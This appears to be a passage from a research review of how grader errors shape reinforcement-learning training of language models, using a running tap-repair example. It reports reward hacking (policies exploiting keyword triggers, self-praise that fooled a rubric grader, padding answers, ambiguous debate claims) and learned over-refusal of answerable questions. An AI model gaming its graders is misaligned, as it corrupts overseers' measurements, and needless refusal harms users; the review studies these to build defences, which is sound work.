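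Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with model judges, whose errors can depend on the program. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704, then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. Each judge was used in only one run, and the judges differed in more than one way, but both accepted over 90% of correct programs. The smaller judge was less precise, and the drop in its policy's score was far larger than the drop from random flips at a rate of 30%.

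### Errors planted in a perfect checker

Systematic errors depend on some property of the answer, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them, which changes their rate during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding one kind of error at a time to an error-free checker.

The task was to add and subtract a few decimal numbers, as in "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756". The policies, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, had no prior instruction training. Each of 500 training steps used 64 new sums and four answers to each, and the training procedure was a close relative of GRPO. The researchers then tested every policy on 500 further sums with the perfect checker:

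| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B, correct | OLMo3-7B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common way of setting out formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
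| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, though OLMo3-7B ended well below the clean result when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The systematic false rejections did almost no lasting damage because both policies stopped using the rejected layout and then learned arithmetic from accurate rewards.

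Egashira and colleagues also tried an extreme case in which the checker rejected every answer in English. Almost every correct answer failed at first, so J was close to zero. Qwen3-1.7B first learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both learned arithmetic after a delay, but neither learned to write a normal answer for someone who reads English, which the accuracy figures don't measure. A strict grader can likewise push a policy towards a style that suits the grader rather than the reader.

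The systematic false acceptances did much more harm. When "Certainly" or a near miss triggered them, the policies improved for a while and then stalled. When "python" triggered them, the policies lost the ability they had started with. The same patterns appeared in repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model. An error rate measured before training would not have predicted the collapse, because few of the original answers contained "python".

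### Why accepting near misses stalled the policy

The near-miss checker is the most like a charitable grader of these. If the right result is 79.637, it accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6, much as a charitable grader accepts Answer B ("With the water off, unscrew the tap") because it is close to what the criterion requires.

At first this leniency helped, since getting nearer to the right number is part of learning to add. But by about step 50, nearly all of the policy's wrong answers were close enough to pass, so the false acceptance rate had risen to almost 1 and J had fallen to almost 0. Nearly every answer in a group then received the same reward, which left GRPO with nothing to reinforce. The policy could still get close to the right number, but it didn't become more precise because precision earned no extra reward.

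The tap criterion could stall in the same way. Once every answer in a group contains either "Shut the main valve" or "With the water off", a charitable grader passes them all and the criterion stops affecting the advantages. If this is the only criterion, the mix of clear and vague answers then stays the same. In a longer rubric, the other criteria still produce differences in reward, so the policy keeps changing, and nothing stops the valve instruction from becoming vaguer.

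Accepting near misses can do more damage than causing a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, the model collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. They suggest that this model could already get close to the right number, so the extra rewards did not push it to improve. Developers usually apply rubric-based training to models of this kind, which can already write a plausible answer about a tap.

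A narrower tolerance isn't always safer. When the checker accepted near misses only above the right number, or only below it, it accepted strictly fewer wrong answers than when it accepted them on both sides, but the trained policies ended up worse, especially OLMo3-7B. Egashira and colleagues think the policies learned to overestimate or underestimate because the reward was one-sided. A charitable grader may have a similar bias if it accepts answers that say too little but rejects answers that add something false, because the policy could then earn more reward by saying less.

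### When false acceptances destroy a skill

The two keywords had different effects because the policies used them differently. They opened with "Certainly" and then solved the sum as usual, but with "python" they wrote something resembling a program and made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage. They compute the advantage that a perfect grader would give each answer, then average it over the answers that contain the pattern. Suppose 8 of 16 answers about the tap are correct, so a perfect grader would give each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If six correct answers and two wrong ones mention flooding, the conditional advantage of mentioning it is (6 − 2) ÷ 8, or +0.5.

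They then planted errors triggered by 51 different three-word phrases, with a separate training run for each. Four of these runs with OLMo3-7B show the range of outcomes:

| Phrase | Share of original answers | Conditional advantage | Correct at the end | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase while adding |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase while adding |
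| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To solve the sum without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the instructions and give no answer |

Phrases that tended to appear in correct work led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first, because training for correct answers made them more common. Phrases that tended to appear in poor work caused a collapse if they were frequent, but if they were rare, they tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' results on planted biases. The policy took longest to exploit self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, but lost the most from it.

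A planted error also did less harm when the checker made it only some of the time. When "python" led to a false acceptance in half of the cases, the policies no longer exploited it and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. At 80%, they learned much more slowly but did not collapse completely. A grader that passes vague answers only sometimes may therefore be less harmful than one that always passes them.

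The effect of charitable reading on training should depend on which answers it favors. Every correct answer mentions turning the water off in some way, so a grader that accepts any such mention rewards a pattern that correlates with correctness, and training is likely to plateau. A grader that accepts any answer containing the word "carefully" could have a worse effect if the policy uses that word mainly when it has no precaution to give. Both predictions extrapolate from an experiment on sums to written advice, where nobody has run a similar test.

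### Wrong programs that passed weak tests

Systematic false acceptances don't always cause a plateau. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares two ways of rewarding Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 programming tasks. Five runs used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs every time. Another five used about a hundred additional tests per task. Each run lasted 400 steps.

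The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the policies trained with them had a solve rate on held-out problems only 0.20 points lower than the others. The analysis puts an upper bound of 0.75 points on that gap, below the 1.5 points set in advance as a meaningful loss. Only about half of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests were really wrong. Most of the others failed because of time limits or faults in those tests.

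The wrong programs did not become more common during training, even when the study extended it to 800 steps. The untrained model already made most of the same mistakes. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs in the sample were different, so the policy had not converged on a single trick.

The structure of the errors helps explain this. When correct and wrong programs in the same group both pass, they receive the same advantage, so training doesn't prefer the wrong ones. Training favours wrong programs alone only when no correct program in the group passes, which happened in 11.9% of the groups where anything passed. Also, a wrong program that passes the tests for one task is of no use on another, so there was no general habit to learn. By contrast, a grader that fills in missing steps makes a similar error on every question about a procedure.

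The study repeated the design with two other small models, but none of the models had more than 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might find weaknesses that these policies missed. In the main experiment, the policies trained on weak tests improved by 1.6 points less on held-out tasks that also had weak tests, but this difference did not appear consistently in the other models.

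### Correct answers that a strict checker misses

Strict grading can also reject many correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 mathematical answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found that the models were wrong about one. The checker had rejected most of the correct answers because of differences in wording, formatting or notation.

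These errors did the most harm early in training, because correct answers to hard questions are rare at that stage. The checker marked every answer wrong for 50% of the questions, while the language models did so for only 35%. For the 15% that make up the difference, the policy had produced at least one correct answer, but it learned nothing from them because every answer received the same zero reward.

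TinyV, the remedy that gave the work its name, is a small language model that takes a second look at rejected answers only. It added about 6% to the cost of training and improved average accuracy on four benchmarks:

| Policy | Rule-based checker | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.2% | 60.0% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the gain came from a benchmark of hard-to-check answers. The checker was also known to reject correct answers to the training questions, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary set. Gupta and Joshi point out that the study doesn't report how many wrong answers TinyV accepts.

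The study is good evidence against rejecting answers for their format, but it doesn't support charitable reading. A literal reader compares meanings, so it would accept an equivalent answer in different notation. TinyV recovers credit for answers that state the right result, whereas a charitable grader may credit a result the answer never states.

### Eleven rejected capitals

A strict grader can also teach a policy to give up on questions it could answer. Yue and Vance studied this in 814 training runs, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each run had 120 steps and used 750 short factual questions. "I don't know" earned half a point, so answering earned more on average only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

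The judges had no reference answers. At its normal threshold, one of them accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35%. It then rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% probability of being correct, below the new threshold of 98%.

Seventeen of the training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama-3.1-8B answered twelve correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. Yue and Vance then asked the model about former states that had not appeared in training. It could name 187 of these capitals before training, but afterward it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them. With four judges at this strictness, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 89–98% of the former states' capitals it could name before training, but only 1–6%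 of those of present-day states.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers:

| Correct answers rejected, of twelve | Llama-3.1-8B refuses | Qwen2.5-7B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 15% |
| Four | 85% | 41% |
| All | 97% | 76% |

The jump at four rejections makes sense given the rewards. If the grader rejects the five wrong answers and accepts all twelve correct ones, answering all seventeen questions earns an average of 12 ÷ 17, or 0.71. If it also rejects four correct answers, the average falls to 0.47, slightly less than "I don't know" earns. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 31% of these capitals even when the grader accepted all twelve correct answers.

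The effect also appeared with a less strict grader, which accepted as many answers as an answer key would. Changing the twelve verdicts from all accepted to all rejected still raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals from 5% to 90%.

The policies could still name the capitals. When the researchers prevented them from answering "I don't know", Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered about 94% of the questions it had refused. It had also become stricter than its judges, refusing to give 62–95% of the capitals that its own judge would have accepted. The judges were less likely to accept some answers about former states than others, but the policy learned to avoid answering nearly all questions in that category.

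A developer could easily miss this loss because the total number of refusals was similar. Policies trained by strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and policies trained with equally frequent random rejections refused 26.6. They differed in which questions they refused. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because most of them rejected the same answers.

Wrong rejections spread over many kinds of question led to more general refusal. On one set of questions, string matching against short reference answers rejected 37–39% of correct replies. After training with this grader, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 70% of new questions and scored slightly below the untrained model. Four of the six Qwen2.5-7B runs produced a model that answered "I don't know" to every question.

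### Which rewarded mistakes spread

Leniency caused a different problem in the same study. Policies memorised wrong answers that a lenient judge had rewarded, but this mostly didn't carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

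Yue and Vance also built a grader whose leniency had no pattern to learn. It accepted 35% of all possible wrong answers, chosen by an arbitrary calculation from the question and the answer. By the end of training, it accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, about the rate expected by chance. As with the weak programming tests, what the policy had learned did not transfer.

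The individual mistakes that the policy learned from the lenient judge did not spread to other questions. The policy still gave more wrong answers to new questions, because it had learned to always answer and never to respond "I don't know". A policy learns to abstain only if training penalizes wrong answers.

In all eight runs, rewarding long answers also led the policy to write longer answers to new questions. This result bears most directly on charitable reading, because vagueness, like length, is a feature of an answer's form. Yue and Vance did not test vagueness, but if a grader rewards "With the water off, unscrew the tap", the policy could plausibly learn to write "With the power off, replace the switch" in answer to a question about wiring.

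In Yue and Vance's experiments, strictness meant how confident the judge had to be that an answer was correct, not how literally it read the answer. The policy therefore couldn't avoid rejection by rewording its answer, and its only safe option was to abstain. In the arithmetic experiments, a policy could avoid a false rejection by changing its layout, and it learned the task. Similarly, if a grader rejects Answer B for its wording, the policy can write "Shut the main valve" instead. Yue and Vance studied only short factual answers. In one attempt with a different task, the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so it remains open whether the effect extends to longer writing.

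### Whether the policy can learn the pattern

After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the policy can find the error and repeat it. This explains why two of the studies seem to disagree. Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect grader "good enough", based mainly on tests with random flips. Zhu and Kang describe noisy data as destructive, based on answer keys filled with a model's own typical mistakes. Those keys lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of them were wrong and 9.8 points when all were. Some judges have accepted answers with no real content, and policies trained against them have ended up producing little else.

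By this test, charitable reading is a risky kind of leniency, because its errors recur across questions and the policy can trigger them by leaving out detail, which requires no knowledge of the subject. Undeserved credit grows under weak rubric graders, as one would expect from such errors. The near-miss experiments suggest that the likely result is a plateau, or something worse if the policy can already write nearly correct answers.

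Strictness about wording is less dangerous if the policy can find an acceptable way to say what it knows. Finding one is harder when the rubric is hidden, because a policy that can't tell which step the grader wants spelled out may spell out every step. If the policy doesn't know the step itself, rewording can't help, and the policy may guess or avoid the subject, as the policies did with the capitals.

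## Tests of ways to make generous grading harder to exploit

Making a grader stricter or more lenient mostly trades one kind of error for the other. Other methods change what the grader checks, how it must justify a pass, or what it may ask. Researchers have tried some of these in training and others only on finished answers.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Some undeserved credit comes from the rubric and not from the grader. If a rubric about France asks only for the name of the capital, an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks however carefully the grader reads it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such gaps before training starts. In their system, RubricArmor, a language model writes a rubric for a question and then the system repeats five steps:

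1. An attacker model writes a complete answer that should pass every criterion but fail the person who asked. It also states what is wrong with the answer.
2. The grader scores the answer. The attack continues only if every criterion passes.
3. A quality judge, which sees neither the criteria nor the scores, checks that the stated fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the fault.
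5. The grader scores the bad answer again. A reviewer model accepts the change if the answer now fails for the right reason and other correct answers could still pass.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

The first test used pairs of fixed answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written in a single attempt gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, averaged over nine sets of pairs. RubricArmor reached 77.1%, and the best rival method reached 74.0%. On one benchmark the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so longer rubrics don't explain the gain. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing out a bad answer.

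The repaired rubrics also raised the accuracy of a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, on that benchmark from 63.4% to 71.5%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a criterion contains the facts needed to judge whether an answer meets it, the grader has to supply fewer facts itself.

They then trained three small policies with rubrics for 2,000 questions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won against a reference model, after a statistical correction for answer length:

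| Policy | Before training | Single-attempt rubrics | Best rival | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

The advantage over the best alternative is small, and close to zero for the strongest policy. The study also didn't count undeserved credits during training, so it offers only indirect evidence that the policies exploited their graders less.

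RubricArmor needs several model calls per round for every question, but the developer makes these calls only once, before training. A more serious weakness is that the same model is used as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If that model accepts closing any valve as correct, it will never report Answer E ("Close the valve under the sink, then unscrew the tap") as a fault.

### Splitting the tap criterion by hand

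A developer can do the same thing without the software. The criterion "Says to shut the main water valve before removing the tap" contains three requirements, and a lenient grader may pass Answer B ("With the water off, unscrew the tap") for meeting two of them. One possible repair is to split it:

1. Tells the reader, directly or in passing, to have the water off.
2. Names the main valve. A general phrase such as "with the water off" is not enough.
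3. Puts this step before unscrewing the tap.

| Answer | Water off | Main valve | Order | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Shut the main valve, then unscrew the tap." | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1.00 |
| B: "With the water off, unscrew the tap." | Pass | Fail | Pass | 0.67 |
| C: "Unscrew the tap carefully so you don't flood the kitchen." | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| D: "Unscrew the tap with a spanner." | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |
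| E: "Close the valve under the sink, then unscrew the tap." | Pass | Fail | Pass | 0.67 |

In a group of answers A to D, the GRPO formula gives A an advantage of +1.35, B +0.58, and C and D −0.96 each. Training therefore encourages B at first but discourages it once the policy writes only answers like A and B, as with partial marks for proofs.

To split the criterion, the developer also has to decide whether the valve under the sink is acceptable. If it is, the second criterion can read "Says which valve to shut, either the main one or the one under the sink". Answer E then gets full marks and Answer B still doesn't. The three new criteria should share the weight of the old one, or the water supply will count three times.

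Splitting a compound criterion is meant to prevent the most common of the three failure types, where a judge gives credit even though only part of the criterion is met. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a typical case where a judge passed a table row because it contained the market, study period and main conclusion, but overlooked other fields the criterion required.

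Requiring an explicit statement can encourage a policy to guess when it can't determine the answer. In an example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a generated rubric gave 64 more points to an answer that asserted a 0% probability than to an honest one, even though a lack of trial evidence doesn't show that the probability is zero. A tap rubric could discourage guessing by giving some credit for "I'm not sure which valve".

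### Changing which criteria count

Yang, Guo and colleagues, whose training runs showed a stronger judge's scores falling while the training grader's rose, also tested a remedy called Rubric Dropout. It ignores a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step but keeps at least three. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Because the selection changes at each step, a policy isn't rewarded every time for a trick that satisfies one criterion. The grader already scores all the criteria in one call, so the method requires no extra grading computation.

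They measured the overclaim fraction, the share of all criteria that the training grader accepts and the stronger judge rejects. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600, in per cent, with no dropout, about 30% and about 50%:

| Policy size and field | Stronger judge's score: none / 30% / 50% | Overclaim fraction: none / 30% / 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 40.4 / 38.9 / 37.2 |
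| 8B, science | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 | 37.3 / 29.8 / 29.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 47.1 / 45.9 / 41.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 | 46.7 / 40.3 / 43.4 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 57.6 / 53.2 / 55.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 | 48.3 / 45.4 / 44.1 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With 50% dropout, the largest science policy fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria made the final scores slightly worse than dropping none.

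Most settings had only one run. The exception was the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout, which scored 26.2 on its first run and 23.1 on its second, no better than the 23.2 without dropout. Gains of two or three points may therefore be due to chance. The gains of six to seven points for the largest science policy are less likely to be.

A variant called Block Dropout removes similarly worded criteria together. If two criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and still rewards the same trick. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement half the time. Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons. The largest gain came from a setting that was repeated, and in the earlier pair of runs Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary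 dropout.

Neither version of dropout corrects a grader that reads too generously. If the tap criterion is dropped, neither Answer A nor Answer B gets credit for it, and if it stays, a grader that would have passed both answers still does. Dropout should work better against tricks like repeated headings than against general vagueness, because a generous grader will still accept vague answers on the remaining criteria. It did preserve some substance, though. At step 600, the stronger judge passed 55.9% of the science criteria that asked for comparisons, versus 41.9% without dropout.

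### Making the grader quote its evidence

One safeguard is to make the grader quote the words that satisfy a criterion before it gives credit. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, tried this on answers from a policy that had learned to praise its own answers. The policy was first trained to imitate answers that a larger model wrote with the rubric in view, and then trained on rubric rewards. One of its answers described a physics derivation without carrying it out, ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria," and got full marks.

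A keyword search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 such answers. The same grader then scored the flagged answers again, this time told not to credit claims of correctness and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it passed. The average score for the whole set fell from 0.830 to 0.422. A program then removed credit where the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer, which lowered the average to 0.404.

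Undeserved credit evidently fell, but Wang, Shi and colleagues added the warning and the order to quote together, so the test can't separate their effects. It also can't show how many good answers lose credit under a quotation rule, because the researchers regraded only suspicious answers. And they applied the rule after training, so the policy had no chance to adapt to it. Their own remedy changed how they prepared the policy and left the training grader the same. Before the rubric rewards began, the policy learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions on its own partial answers. The keyword search flagged only 1.7% of that policy's answers.

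A quotation check works less well when a grader gives credit for implied content. A generous grader can quote "With the water off" from Answer B, and a program will confirm that the answer contains those words, but someone still has to decide whether they name the main valve. For this reason, *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) separates finding a cited source from checking that it supports the claim.

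A judge may also ignore evidence it has just written down. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim and then gave a verdict. When a judge wrongly gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, its own list usually included the opposing evidence. Extra writing can even make a judge less accurate. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5% when a judge had to restate the source material before looking for errors in summaries.

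Fixed rules can stop a judge from overriding its evidence, as in two systems that check finished texts. The fact-checking system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) accepts a "supported" verdict only if the judge has rated at least one passage as supporting the claim with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise a program changes the verdict to "not enough information". *FactReview* (2026), which checks claims in scientific papers, compared fixed rules with letting a model make the final decision from the same evidence. The rate of false support was 6.8% with the rules and 12.4% with the model.

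*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a related rule in training. A model extracts a value from the answer, and a program checks it. The model isn't allowed to extract a judgement such as "correct". For the tap question, the model would report which valve to shut, according to the answer, and the program would compare that with "main valve". For Answer B, the model should report "none named". A generous model could still report "main valve", but a developer reading a sample of the extracted values would notice.

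### Asking the writer what it meant

A grader could ask about an unclear answer, as examiners already do, instead of interpreting it. The automated examiner in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) has instructions to demand specifics when a student is vague, for example by asking for a number.

In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) tested typed examinations with follow-up questions. One model interviews the student without seeing the rubric. A second, hidden model compares the conversation with the rubric and tells the first what to ask next. A student gets full credit for a point made unprompted or after a general request such as "can you say more?", partial credit for a point made only after a specific question, and no credit for repeating what the interviewer said.

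The hidden model applied this rule too generously. In a class of 11 students, it gave the top grade to 20 of 40 graded attempts, while a different model that read the finished transcripts gave that grade to two. The original model also graded more harshly when it read finished transcripts, so grading during the conversation seems to have caused most of the leniency. The harsher grades weren't necessarily right, since the two researchers gave the same grade to only six of ten transcripts.

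A test with a simulated student showed one way the leniency arises. The student knew everything but gave only one fact per question. Under the rules it deserved at most the second-highest grade, but it got the highest because the hidden model had leaked terms from the reference answer into the questions. Challen and Zilles now recommend using the live grades only to steer the conversation and taking the final grade from a second reading of the whole transcript.

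A training grader that gave full credit after a follow-up would encourage policies to behave like that simulated student. A policy could write "With the water off" every time and name the valve only when asked. Partial credit for prompted answers would still reward an explicit first answer more, but nobody in this study trained a policy on such rewards. The median examination cost $0.27 in model calls, so examining 16 answers to each of 1,000 questions would cost about $4,300. A single follow-up question would be much cheaper.

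A follow-up question also may not reveal what the first answer meant. A policy that replies "the main valve" may be choosing the best meaning now that someone has asked. Researchers at OpenAI met this problem in 2019, in debates where one expert defended the right answer to a physics question, another defended a wrong one, and a non-expert judged. The dishonest debater would make an ambiguous claim and settle its meaning later. Someone could argue, for example, that there are five primes up to 10 because three lie between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). The argument counts 5 twice, but each half looks true if the speaker can change what "between" means.

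The researchers' solution was cross-examination, in which a debater could question a copy of its opponent that had seen only the earlier part of the debate. The copy had to say what a claim meant without knowing which meaning would be convenient later. They thought this helped in practice, but long arguments that neither side fully understood remained a problem.

A grader could borrow the method by showing the question and Answer B, without the criterion, to several separate copies of the policy and asking each which valve the answer refers to. If they disagree, the wording is ambiguous. If they all answer "the main valve", the policy probably associates the advice with that valve, but the person at the sink may not. For advice, it would be more useful to ask a model standing in for the reader, "Which valve will you close?"

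### Refusing credit for hints and penalising false impressions

The contrast between *Bronston* and fraud law suggested a grading rule that gives no credit for hints but deducts points for false impressions.

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to change a tap with the water on, and a policy gives four answers: "No, shut the main valve first", "I'm not sure", "Ask a plumber" and "Plenty of people have done it". If the grader awards points but never deducts them, the first answer has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each, so training discourages the misleading last answer no more than the honest "I'm not sure". If the grader also deducts a point from the last answer, the advantages are +1.41 for the first answer, 0 for the two cautious ones and −1.41 for the last.

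None of the training experiments described so far compared this rule with an even-handed one. *V-Rubrics* (2026) trains models to describe images faithfully, using a reward that is uneven in a different way. An answer earns partial credit for each criterion it meets, but one confirmed fault cancels all its credit. This makes penalties heavier without changing how much implied meaning the grader reads into an answer. Combining this reward with penalties for what an answer implies would be risky, because one oversensitive reading could cancel a good answer's whole reward. A grading prompt from Wang, Shi and colleagues is closer to the rule discussed here, because it withdraws credit for unsupported claims and leaves penalties unchanged. However, they used it to evaluate finished models, not to train them.

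The rule also needs a limit so that graders don't penalise the same omission twice. Answer C already gets no credit for the missing valve. A further deduction makes sense only if the answer gives the reader a definite false belief, such as that the water can stay on. Some existing rubrics do penalise omissions alone. For example, one HealthBench criterion on neck pain deducts five points if the answer doesn't advise seeing a professional about worsening symptoms.

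### Longer answers as a side effect

Crediting only explicit statements can encourage a policy to spell out everything, and a medical rubric that Yang, Guo and colleagues reprint illustrates this. The question asks for the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, which one sentence could answer. The 16 criteria also require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two synonyms for the injury used at least twice each. Two criteria reward a focused or brief answer, but the other 14 easily outweigh them. In the team's science runs without dropout, every answer late in training reached the length limit.

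The graders may not be favouring length itself. Lin found no length bias in judges that marked examination answers with a rubric. A longer answer can meet more criteria, and the extra text is sometimes useful. Wang, Shi and colleagues found derivations, stated assumptions and unit checks in the longer science answers they inspected.

RubricArmor's results suggest that better criteria needn't produce padding, since its policies kept their lead after the correction for length. But that correction was applied in the evaluation, so it didn't reward the policies for brevity during training. Wang, Shi and colleagues penalised overlong answers in all their training runs, so their results don't show what effect the penalty had. The evidence for penalising errors is also indirect, since it comes from the HealthBench comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues.

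A length penalty can remove only padding that the rubric doesn't reward. If the penalty subtracts 0.001 from the reward for each word, including "Shut the main valve" reduces the reward by 0.004, far less than an essential criterion adds. Thirty further precautions of ten words each reduce it by 0.3, so the policy should drop them if they aren't in the rubric. If they make up half the rubric's weight, they add 0.5 and stay in the answer, and the developer has to shorten the rubric instead.
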